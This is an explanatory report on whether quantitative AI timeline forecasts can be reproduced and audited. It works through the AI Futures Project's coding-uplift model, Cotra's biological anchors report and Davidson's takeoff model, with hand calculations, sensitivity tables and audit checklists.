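# Can quantitative AI timeline models be reproduced and audited?

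## What a timeline model is and what checking one involves

An AI timeline model is an explicit calculation that produces a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for some milestone in artificial intelligence. Older models mostly forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Some newer ones forecast narrower events, such as the point where AI can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A model's parameters are the numbers that go into the calculation, whether they were measured, such as the growth in computing power, or chosen by judgement.

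These dates matter in policy arguments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and on that basis they called for a pause or slowdown in frontier development. Anyone who doubts such a conclusion, or wants to rely on it, has reason to ask how the date was produced and whether someone else could reproduce it.

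Expert surveys and forecasting markets also produce dates, but they give a checker much less to examine. A survey asks researchers when they expect a milestone and reports the spread of answers. A forecasting platform pools many people's guesses, and a market does the same with money at stake. In September 2026, a reader of the blog run by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, noted that the platform Metaculus had a median date of February 2033 for artificial general intelligence. A checker can look up how Metaculus combines forecasts and can eventually score them. But there is no worksheet behind the date to check for wrong numbers, as there is, at least in principle, with a model. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because modellers often set their parameters by asking experts or consulting their own intuition.

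### Four families of model

In a biological anchors model, the modeller estimates how much computation a human brain performs, or how much went into a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution, and uses that figure as a guide to how much it would take to train an AI of similar ability. The forecast date is roughly when someone could afford that much computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the main example. The first step is the difficult one because nobody has a direct test of which biological quantity, if any, is the right guide.

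Compute-based models keep the link between computation and ability and add a simulation of how investment, chip supply and research effort grow, and how AI speeds up research once it can do part of the work. Tom Davidson's 2023 model is one example. The central quantity is usually effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and algorithms now need a tenth of the computation they needed in the base year, the effective compute is 10²⁷ operations. Calculating that efficiency gain requires choosing a measure of ability, because it compares the computation needed to train equally good models. The AI Futures Project, whose own main model uses effective compute, acknowledges this and adds that treating training compute as a single number that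 determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

Economic growth models treat AI as part of economic history. David Roodman's model fits a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years and calculates when the curve reaches infinity. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, simulates an economy in which investors pay for computing power and AI gradually takes over tasks from workers. The milestone in these models tends to be a growth rate or a share of tasks automated, so it is only loosely connected to any particular AI system.

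Benchmark extrapolation takes a series of test results, fits a trend, and extends it to whatever level the modeller equates with the milestone. Much recent work uses the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Before extrapolating, the modeller has to decide which data points to keep. Epoch AI prepared its benchmark data in four ways, counting only record-setting models in one version and only mainline releases from three large companies in another, and found that its broad conclusions held in all four. The level chosen to represent the milestone is harder to defend than the trend. Benchmark extrapolation also overlaps with compute-based modelling. The AI Futures Project's main model is compute-based, but for a while it used a benchmark trend to set the end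 point.

### One model worked by hand

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which presents a model small enough to check with a calculator. The model is meant as a simpler companion to the full simulation in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its milestone is Automated Coder, AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues had been using time horizons to identify this milestone, but they could not say which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does. So they turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

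An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. The model therefore tracks the excess over 1, and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady pace:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The excess over 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028, the same month shown in the model's own web app.

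Now change one parameter at a time and leave the others at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Change | Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Low estimate of present uplift | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| High estimate of present uplift | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
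| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| Higher target | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

This is a sensitivity analysis, which varies the parameters to see how much each one changes the output. The target matters little. Raising it from 20x to 32x is less than one doubling and adds under four months. Present uplift matters a great deal, especially near 1, where small differences in the measurement become large ratios. Lowering it from 1.2x to 1.04x adds almost a year. At 1x or below, the formula gives no date.

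That last case is a real possibility for the 1.04x figure, which comes from a trial by METR (2026). In the trial, 57 experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Among the 47 newly recruited developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.04x, with a confidence interval from 15% less time to 9% more. For the ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study, tasks took 18% less time, a speed-up of about 1.2x, and the interval again includes a slowdown. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

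The table above varies one parameter at a time, but all three are uncertain at once. Modellers usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges and collect the resulting dates. For the uplift model, each run would draw a present uplift, a doubling time and a target, then compute the months. Some thousands of runs would give a probability distribution over dates. That distribution is only as reliable as the ranges, and for most parameters in this field someone also has to choose the range by judgement.

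### Five things a checker can do

Someone checking a timeline model can reproduce its computation, look for coding errors, trace its parameters to evidence, change its assumptions, or re-run it with new inputs. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Reproducing the computation is the easiest check, and the 21-month figure above could be computed in one line. For a large simulation, the checker needs the code, the exact parameter file behind the published figure and, ideally, the random number generator's seed. A successful re-run shows that the published number came from the published model, but it isn't evidence that the model is right, because it repeats every mistake in the original.

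To find those mistakes, someone has to read the code or compare outputs that should agree. In August or September, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog compared two pages of the model's website. With the uplift method selected, one page had AI replacing human researchers in June 2028 and the other gave a median of November 2028. The gap may be a bug, or it may arise because a single run with every parameter at its median generally does not produce the median of many random runs. A reader can't tell which from the two pages. There are also small errors in the prose. Lifland and colleagues describe "more than three doublings" in under a year as "a 3.6 month doubling time", but 3.6 is the number of doublings between the two survey results under discussion. They seem to have written the count in place of the duration. The error has no effect on the later work, because Kokotajlo went on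 to use 5 months.

The uplift model's parameters are difficult to trace. The doubling time starts from surveys of staff at Anthropic, the AI company, which put coding uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months, on the grounds that the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then went to 5 months, partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, whose "subjective sense" was that the doubling is slower. According to a footnote in the post, the 1.25x is a median from people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. The trend therefore compares different kinds of average, and quite possibly different groups of people.

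The surveys are hard to inspect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there is virtually no public information about the April survey, including what the question was and how long people spent on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll from March 2026, perhaps the same exercise, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Producing four times as much is still ambiguous. Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of "uplift". One is how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Another is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is likely to be a bigger number because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's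 low-confidence guess for the stricter, company-wide meaning was about 1.55x.

Changing the assumptions means answering the same question with a different method to see whether the answer changes. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated uplift from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, which in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times the 2021–2024 level per person per day. If coding took a fraction β of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else in the job got faster, a standard production function from economics (Cobb-Douglas) gives a total uplift of 8^β. With β at one half, that is 2.83x. Kwa then varied how easily coding can substitute for other research work, across a fourfold range, and the estimate stayed within 3% of 2.83x.

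Kwa points out that this apparent robustness is partly a mathematical coincidence, because the sensitivity nearly vanishes when the code multiple is close to e², about 7.4. A sensitivity analysis can be correct and still leave out the parameter that matters most, as this one did by holding β at one half. With β at 0.3 the same formula gives 1.9x, and with β at 0.7 it gives 4.3x. Kwa says that a more thorough analysis should vary β. Wordier code would also change the result. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, a more detailed version of the calculation gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

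Kwa's calculation also raises a problem for the three-parameter model. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the researcher's total output rises 2.83-fold, but the coding part of the job speeds up eightfold, and Kwa calls the eightfold figure "coding uplift". With 8x in the August formula, Automated Coder is seven months away. Kokotajlo's 2x is also called coding uplift, so a checker would want to settle whether the two figures measure the same quantity before arguing about the doubling time.

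One reader of the August post raised a deeper objection about the model's structure, asking why any speed-up of human programmers, however large, should show that AI can manage without them. Someone replied in the thread that AI is taking over coding work bit by bit, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how much work remains. That seems reasonable up to a point, but it is an assumption about how automation proceeds, and recomputing the model's results will not test it.

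Re-running a model with new inputs keeps its structure and brings in later measurements. The AI Futures Project had to do this within three months. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They returned to the full model, kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and got a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace human researchers. In August Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on that happening before 2029.

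The new input is harder to trace than the old ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can follow the calculation from 1.7x onwards and read METR's account of what is missing, but they cannot retrace how METR got from the evidence to its estimate.

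### Terms and a checklist

Researchers use "reproducible" for several of these activities. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted them under eight headings. Three of the headings come from the Association for Computing Machinery: repeatability means that the original authors can get their result again, reproducibility means that a different team can get it with the authors' code and data, and replicability means that a different team gets a matching result with different code or data. Another heading, adaptability, covers applying the original code to new data and accounts for only 4% of the papers. The paper's summary table describes the original authors doing this, but its main text describes a different team doing it.

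In this report, *computational reproduction* means running the original code and data and getting the published numbers. *Reanalysis* means asking the same question with different code, a different method or a changed assumption to see whether the conclusion holds. A *re-run with new inputs* keeps the model's structure but replaces its parameters with later measurements. Any of these checks is *independent* if the people doing it did not build the model.

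Seven questions apply to every model, and the uplift model of August 2026 shows what answers look like.

| Item | Question | The uplift model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Can an outsider run it? | Yes: a one-line formula and a public web app |
| Parameter sources | Does each number have a stated origin? | Mostly, though one input is a private estimate |
| Data | Can an outsider get the measurements? | METR released its trial data; Anthropic said little about its survey |
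| Version history | Can one see what changed, and when? | Dated updates, with an appendix of changes in August |
| Uncertainty | Does the model give a range, and where does the range come from? | The formula gives one date; the authors publish ranges for their overall forecasts |
| Published reviews | Has anyone outside the team examined it in writing? | Readers' comments under the post |
| Judgemental adjustments | Did the forecaster change the output for reasons outside the model? | Yes, and each author gives reasons |

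The ranges in the uncertainty row can differ widely between forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They share a model and have most of the same evidence, so the forty-year gap between their upper bounds comes from the parameters each chose and how each adjusted the output afterwards.

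Those later changes are judgemental adjustments, and code cannot reproduce them. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier. Judgement can also affect the parameters before the model runs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift numbers. They found it mildly encouraging that extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, but this agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because the same few people, with the same possible bias, picked the parameters for all three.

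Lifland lengthened the model's forecast to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland had done the same with an earlier model, moving its date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked closer to right. By November all the authors expected AI that replaces human researchers, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027.

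## The biological anchors report of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report of more than 200 pages that shaped much of the later work on AI timelines. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), mention a survey of what people deferred to when forming their views on timelines. Only people's own reasoning ("inside view") ranked above Cotra's report.

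Cotra asked in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model by roughly the methods of 2020, rather than forecasting transformative AI directly. Epoch AI, which published a walkthrough of the report in 2022, notes that the answer could serve as a soft upper bound, because this route is unusually brute-force and someone might find a cheaper one first.

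### The computation required

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) sets out six hypotheses, or anchors, about how much computation a transformative model would need, and gives each a weight. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from Epoch AI's walkthrough.

| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
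| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized computation with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
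| None of these | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, and then by 10⁴ operations per second per animal, about what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies a brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. She then multiplies that by about 1,000, partly because AI systems already learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

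The three network anchors take more steps:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the AI performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of training examples, and it grows with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the system helped. H is about one second for guessing the next word, but it could be months for a skill that only shows over months of work. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. It spans nine orders of magnitude, and the computation is proportional to it.

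The weights are judgements, and Cotra says people with other intuitions could reasonably choose differently. The last 10% covers the possibility that even 10⁴¹ operations would not be enough, in which case the model assumes no transformative AI this century. She thought 25% was defensible for this possibility but did not see how anyone could defend 50%, partly because AI systems had already learned to recognise objects with vastly less computation than evolution spent on eyesight.

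Cotra also reduced the probability at the low end. The game-playing system AlphaStar took 10²³ operations to train in 2019, and if that were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one already. She set the probability below that level to about zero and discounted everything from there up to 10²⁷, by less at higher levels. This removed around 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and very little from most of the others.

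### The year someone can afford it

The supply side starts in 2025, when Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Three trends then close the gap:

- Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows with GDP at 3% a year.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after about six orders of magnitude.
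- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a cap that differs by anchor.

A reader can do a rough version of the calculation by hand. In 2025 a project can spend $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations at 4 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is 75 million times as many, or 7.9 orders of magnitude more. Spending grows 1.41x a year, price-performance grows 1.32x, and algorithmic progress adds 1.26x if the requirement halves every three years. Together these give about 2.35x a year, which would close the gap in 21 years, in 2046. But spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, which slows growth and delays the date to about 2048.

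The full model repeats this calculation for every anchor, using distributions for the requirement, and combines the results by weight. The hand calculation comes close to the model's median because the medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of the mixture.

### Which median Cotra published

Later writers give different dates for the report's median forecast. Epoch AI's walkthrough, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, puts the model's median at 2052, with about an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100. It adds that Cotra then chose 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* takes 2050 from the fourth part of the report, along with a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, gives 2052. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, puts the 50% mark at about 2055.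 Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, gives 2053.

The model's output is 2052, while Cotra's published best guess is 2050. The difference is trivial next to the gap between 2040 and 2090, but a reproduction of the calculation should yield 2052.

### What Cotra released

| Item | The biological anchors report |
| --- | --- |
| Code | A public Python notebook for the requirement; spreadsheets for the dates |
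| Parameter sources | Explained at length, though many are openly guesses |
| Data | Public files on chip prices and past training runs |
| Version history | A draft in Google Docs, with a warning of substantial edits to come |
| Uncertainty | Distributions for the requirement; single values for the supply trends |
| Published reviews | A public folder of reviews, and essays by outside critics |
| Judgemental adjustments | The weights, the low-end cut, and the rounding to 2050 |

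Three completed spreadsheets (best guess, conservative and aggressive) and a blank template let readers change a setting and see how the forecast date changed. The notebook also linked to Elicit, a forecasting platform, so readers could see other people's estimates for some parameters. Cotra (2020) wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that most of her effort had gone into the structure. In the report itself, she asked people not to share key graphs widely on social media. The report was still a draft when Epoch AI described it in 2022, and it had already informed work on AI governance.

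Small discrepancies are hard to settle because the draft has no numbered versions. Epoch AI's walkthrough gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights. Epoch may have copied the weights incorrectly or taken them from another draft. A copying error seems more likely, because a spreadsheet from a later re-run has the weights in Cotra's order.

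Some parameters are also hard to trace despite all the documentation. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* tries to retrace a 2.5-year doubling time for spending. The figure seems to combine a two-year doubling time up to 2040 with slower growth later, but the post's author was still "a bit confused" about how Cotra arrived at it.

### Reviews and re-runs

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, before the public release. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Later outside critics mostly criticized either the method or one particular input.

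The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computing hardware, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even re-running evolution becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replied that this was one background assumption among several, and that the model was still useful because it turned that assumption into a date. That reply seems right but incomplete. A point nostalgebraist added almost as an aside turned out to matter more than the main argument: the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and Cotra admitted to having spent little time on it.

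Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that measuring how much one uses reveals almost nothing about how much the other needs, and that researchers would probably find a new approach before anyone could afford to brute-force the old one. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the forecast of 2050 was thirty years away, which fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put its arrival thirty years in the future. Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If a crude method becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have succeeded by then with that method or a better one. Karnofsky also thought it had been reasonable throughout the last few decades to forecast that AI was a few decades away,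 so the report's resemblance to earlier forecasts was not a serious flaw.

Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on the direction of the error, though his view of the mechanism has held up less well. In the same essay, he suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, but most of the progress since then has come from scaling.

Ahuja and Schmidt examined only the evolution anchor, working about ten hours a week for two months. They collected criticisms of it and the size of the change each implied. One critic wanted to add the computation needed to simulate an environment for the animals, 4 × 10²⁹ operations or more, which is negligible compared with Cotra's central figure of 10⁴¹. Another would simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt made their own estimate by converting the energy the Earth receives from the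 Sun into operations at the efficiency of a human body. They got about 2 × 10⁴⁰, a fifth of Cotra's figure, and regard this as an upper limit. The correction equals a year or two of growth in supply, and the anchor has only a tenth of the weight, so the median hardly changes.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, would have cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%, arguing that evolution is an inefficient way to search. Hobbhahn's more important criticism was that the model was overconfident. Cotra had entered the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress as "static singular values", whereas distributions that change over time would have given a wider spread of dates. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

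In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar re-ran the model, replacing several of Cotra's supply parameters with median forecasts from superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) who had taken part in a 2022 tournament. The chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years. But they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million, where Cotra had $1 billion, and expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. These spending values were much worse than Cotra's, and the re-run moved the forecast in the wrong direction despite the better value for algorithms.

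Cotra changed her own mind in 2022 and moved her personal median to 2040, which had been the aggressive case two years before.

### The growth rate, six years on

By 2025 there was enough data to check the trends directly. John Crox had collected Epoch AI's figures when he re-ran Tom Davidson's later model, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast as well in Astral Codex Ten. Effective compute had grown about 10.7x a year, whereas Alexander says Cotra and Davidson both forecast 3.6x. The actual growth combined a 3.6x annual increase in computation with a 3.0x annual improvement in algorithms. Cotra had projected that algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year.

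Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the milestone as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate, the time to cross it is:

- at 3.6x a year: 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 21.6 years
- at 10.7x a year: 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, that is the difference between about 2042 and about 2032. Most of the difference comes from the correction to algorithmic progress. Correcting only that figure, from 1.3x to 3.0x, gives 13.1 years, while correcting only the growth in computation gives 17.9 years.

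Cotra's settings from 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.3x and 2.6x, as in the hand calculation above, which is less than 3.6x. The 3.6x figure may include the rapid growth in spending that she expected between 2020 and 2025. It also happens to equal the measured growth in computation alone, so the two are easy to confuse. If the lower range is the right comparison, the model was further off than Alexander's figures suggest.

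Cotra had identified algorithmic progress as the weak point. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main components. According to her main source, the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task, and a transformative task might need progress on several problems at once. She expected many readers to want a different value, and some to prefer a faster one.

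The data has so far tested only the model's inputs, so it doesn't settle whether 2050 was wrong. Cotra's milestone is demanding, since the world economy would grow by something like 20% to 30% a year at that point, and one commenter on the retrospective still had a median of about 2045 for it.

Alexander's verdict was fairly kind. He thought the framework had held up, the anchors at the two extremes had roughly cancelled out, and one bad estimate had spoiled the result. A commenter on LessWrong disputed nearly all of this, arguing that an anchor made almost entirely of nematodes should have warned everyone that the process producing the estimates had lost contact with reality, and that absurd numbers cancelling out does not justify the numbers left in the middle. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, since five such errors, if independent, typically compound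 to a factor of less than five. It fails when the error in one guess has no limit. The commenter also thought that test-time compute, in which a model spends more computation while answering, was exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Another commenter replied that it had provided about two years of progress and then quickly became expensive.

The complaint about cancelling errors is fair, because two bad estimates that happen to balance don't help a checker judge the next model. But the stronger claim, that the framework was worthless, is hard to reconcile with how much of the error came from a growth rate. Someone with better data could have corrected that rate without changing the anchors.

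### Whether a sensitivity analysis would have caught it

Cotra examined the model's sensitivity to its parameters informally, through adjustable spreadsheets and comments on which parameters mattered. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis, with distributions in place of single values, would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Readers can try this with the hand calculation by changing one input at a time.

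| Change | Date |
| --- | --- |
| None (medium horizon, requirement halves every 3 years) | 2048 |
| Short horizon | 2039 |
| Long horizon | 2059 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, total gain capped at 1,000x | 2043 |
| Requirement halves every 13 months, no cap | 2039 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, no cap | 2035 |

The cap on total algorithmic gains makes a large difference. The superforecaster re-run, which kept Cotra's weights, limited these gains to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. With that limit, no rate of algorithmic progress brings the date before about 2043, because spending and cheaper chips still have to cover the rest of the gap. Anyone who varied the rate but not the cap would have seen the date move by five years, compared with twenty for the horizon length, and would reasonably have focused on the horizon length. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic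 progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views holds only if the cap is also removed.

The range for algorithmic progress would also have been a problem. The fastest rate in the evidence Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9x a year, so a distribution built from that evidence would have given little weight to 3x. A formal analysis would probably have ranked algorithmic progress as important, behind horizon length, and still have put too little probability on the early 2030s. It might have been useful mainly for showing where more research would help. Nobody could look up the effective horizon of a transformative task, but a few months of research on algorithmic progress could have narrowed the range for that parameter.

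Varying the numbers also doesn't test the reasoning behind them. In 2026 a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, raised an objection that was new to Alexander, who shared it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient AI was than the brain partly by comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same result twenty years earlier or later, yet the model applies the estimate to the algorithms of 2020 and measures progress from that year. If the true base year were five years off, the compute requirement would be wrong by about half an order of magnitude at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and by more than two orders of magnitude at the measured rate.

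## Davidson's takeoff model of 2023

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve at fixed rates until somebody can afford the training run, and AI contributes nothing to research before then. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's estimate of the computation required but replaces the fixed rates with a simulated economy, in which partly capable AI speeds up the research that leads to more capable AI. Davidson built this simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, mainly to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The model also gives a date for full automation, and the later rechecks mostly concern that date.

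"Readily" means that companies could profitably hand the task to AI after at most a year of adjusting their workflows, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The date is therefore when AI could do the work, which may be well before it actually does.

### From compute to automated research

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ computer operations (FLOP) with 2020 algorithms. He assumes this is ten times what Cotra's transformative AI would take. He then estimates what he calls the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more training computation an AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, so training an AI to do 20% of the tasks would take 10³² FLOP.

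Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the gap is thin. He guesses from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3 that getting from 20% to 100% would take about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating "heroically" from human brain size, where a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, gives about two. He settled on four and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

The simulation then works out how fast AI developers cross the gap:

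effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

takeoff time ≈ gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

If people do all the research, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of four takes eight years. But hardware and software don't improve by themselves. Their growth depends on research:

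growth in efficiency = returns × growth in cumulative research input

Using historical data, he estimated the returns at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

AI enters the model through the research input. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*). Running many more AIs raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Economists call this kind of formula a CES production function, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three of them,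 for hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services.

At each time step, the simulation computes the size of the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can do. It raises research and economic output accordingly, then updates hardware, software and spending for the next step. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows faster.

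Extra bottlenecks in the full simulation stretch the eight-year takeoff to about twelve years, and automation then cuts it to about five, a speed-up of roughly 2.5x. Davidson compared this speed-up with a hand calculation. Let *x* be the fraction of the distance to full automation that remains. At a constant speed of 1, the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. If automation makes the speed 1/*x*, the last 80% takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster. The agreement is some evidence that the code does what Davidson intended, but not that the parameters are right.

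### Which date to reproduce

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023) explains that Epoch coded the model, ran the experiments and built a public website where anyone can change the parameters. Davidson and Epoch also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws. The forecast includes several dates that a reader could try to reproduce.

| Calculation | Full automation | Takeoff |
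| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-guess parameters, in the report | 2044 | 5 years |
| Best-guess settings on the website, as later users quote them | 2040 | about 3.5 years |
| Monte Carlo median, in the report | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Monte Carlo median, in the *Description* | 2045 | 3.6 years |
| Monte Carlo with a median requirement of about 10³¹ | 2033 | 1.7 years |

The difference between 2044 and 2040 probably comes from a feature that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. Davidson says this feature shortens the best-guess timeline by about five years. The *Description* is on a development copy of the website, so its medians may come from another version of the code or parameters.

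The documents contain other mismatches. Davidson puts the wake-up threshold at 6% in his main text and 3% in a footnote. He measures the training requirement with the algorithms of 2020, whereas Epoch's website uses those of 2022. Two years of software progress amounts to a factor of only 1.7 at Davidson's assumed rate, but a factor of nine at the threefold annual improvement that Epoch later measured.

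The sampling is a bigger obstacle to reproducing the Monte Carlo result. Davidson says no sampled parameter can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values. But the code's instructions, in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range. Someone would have to read the code to find out which is right.

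| Item | The Full Takeoff Model |
| --- | --- |
| Code | Public, with commands for each analysis and a warning that it needs cleaning up |
| Parameter sources | Justifications on the website and in the report; several are admitted guesses |
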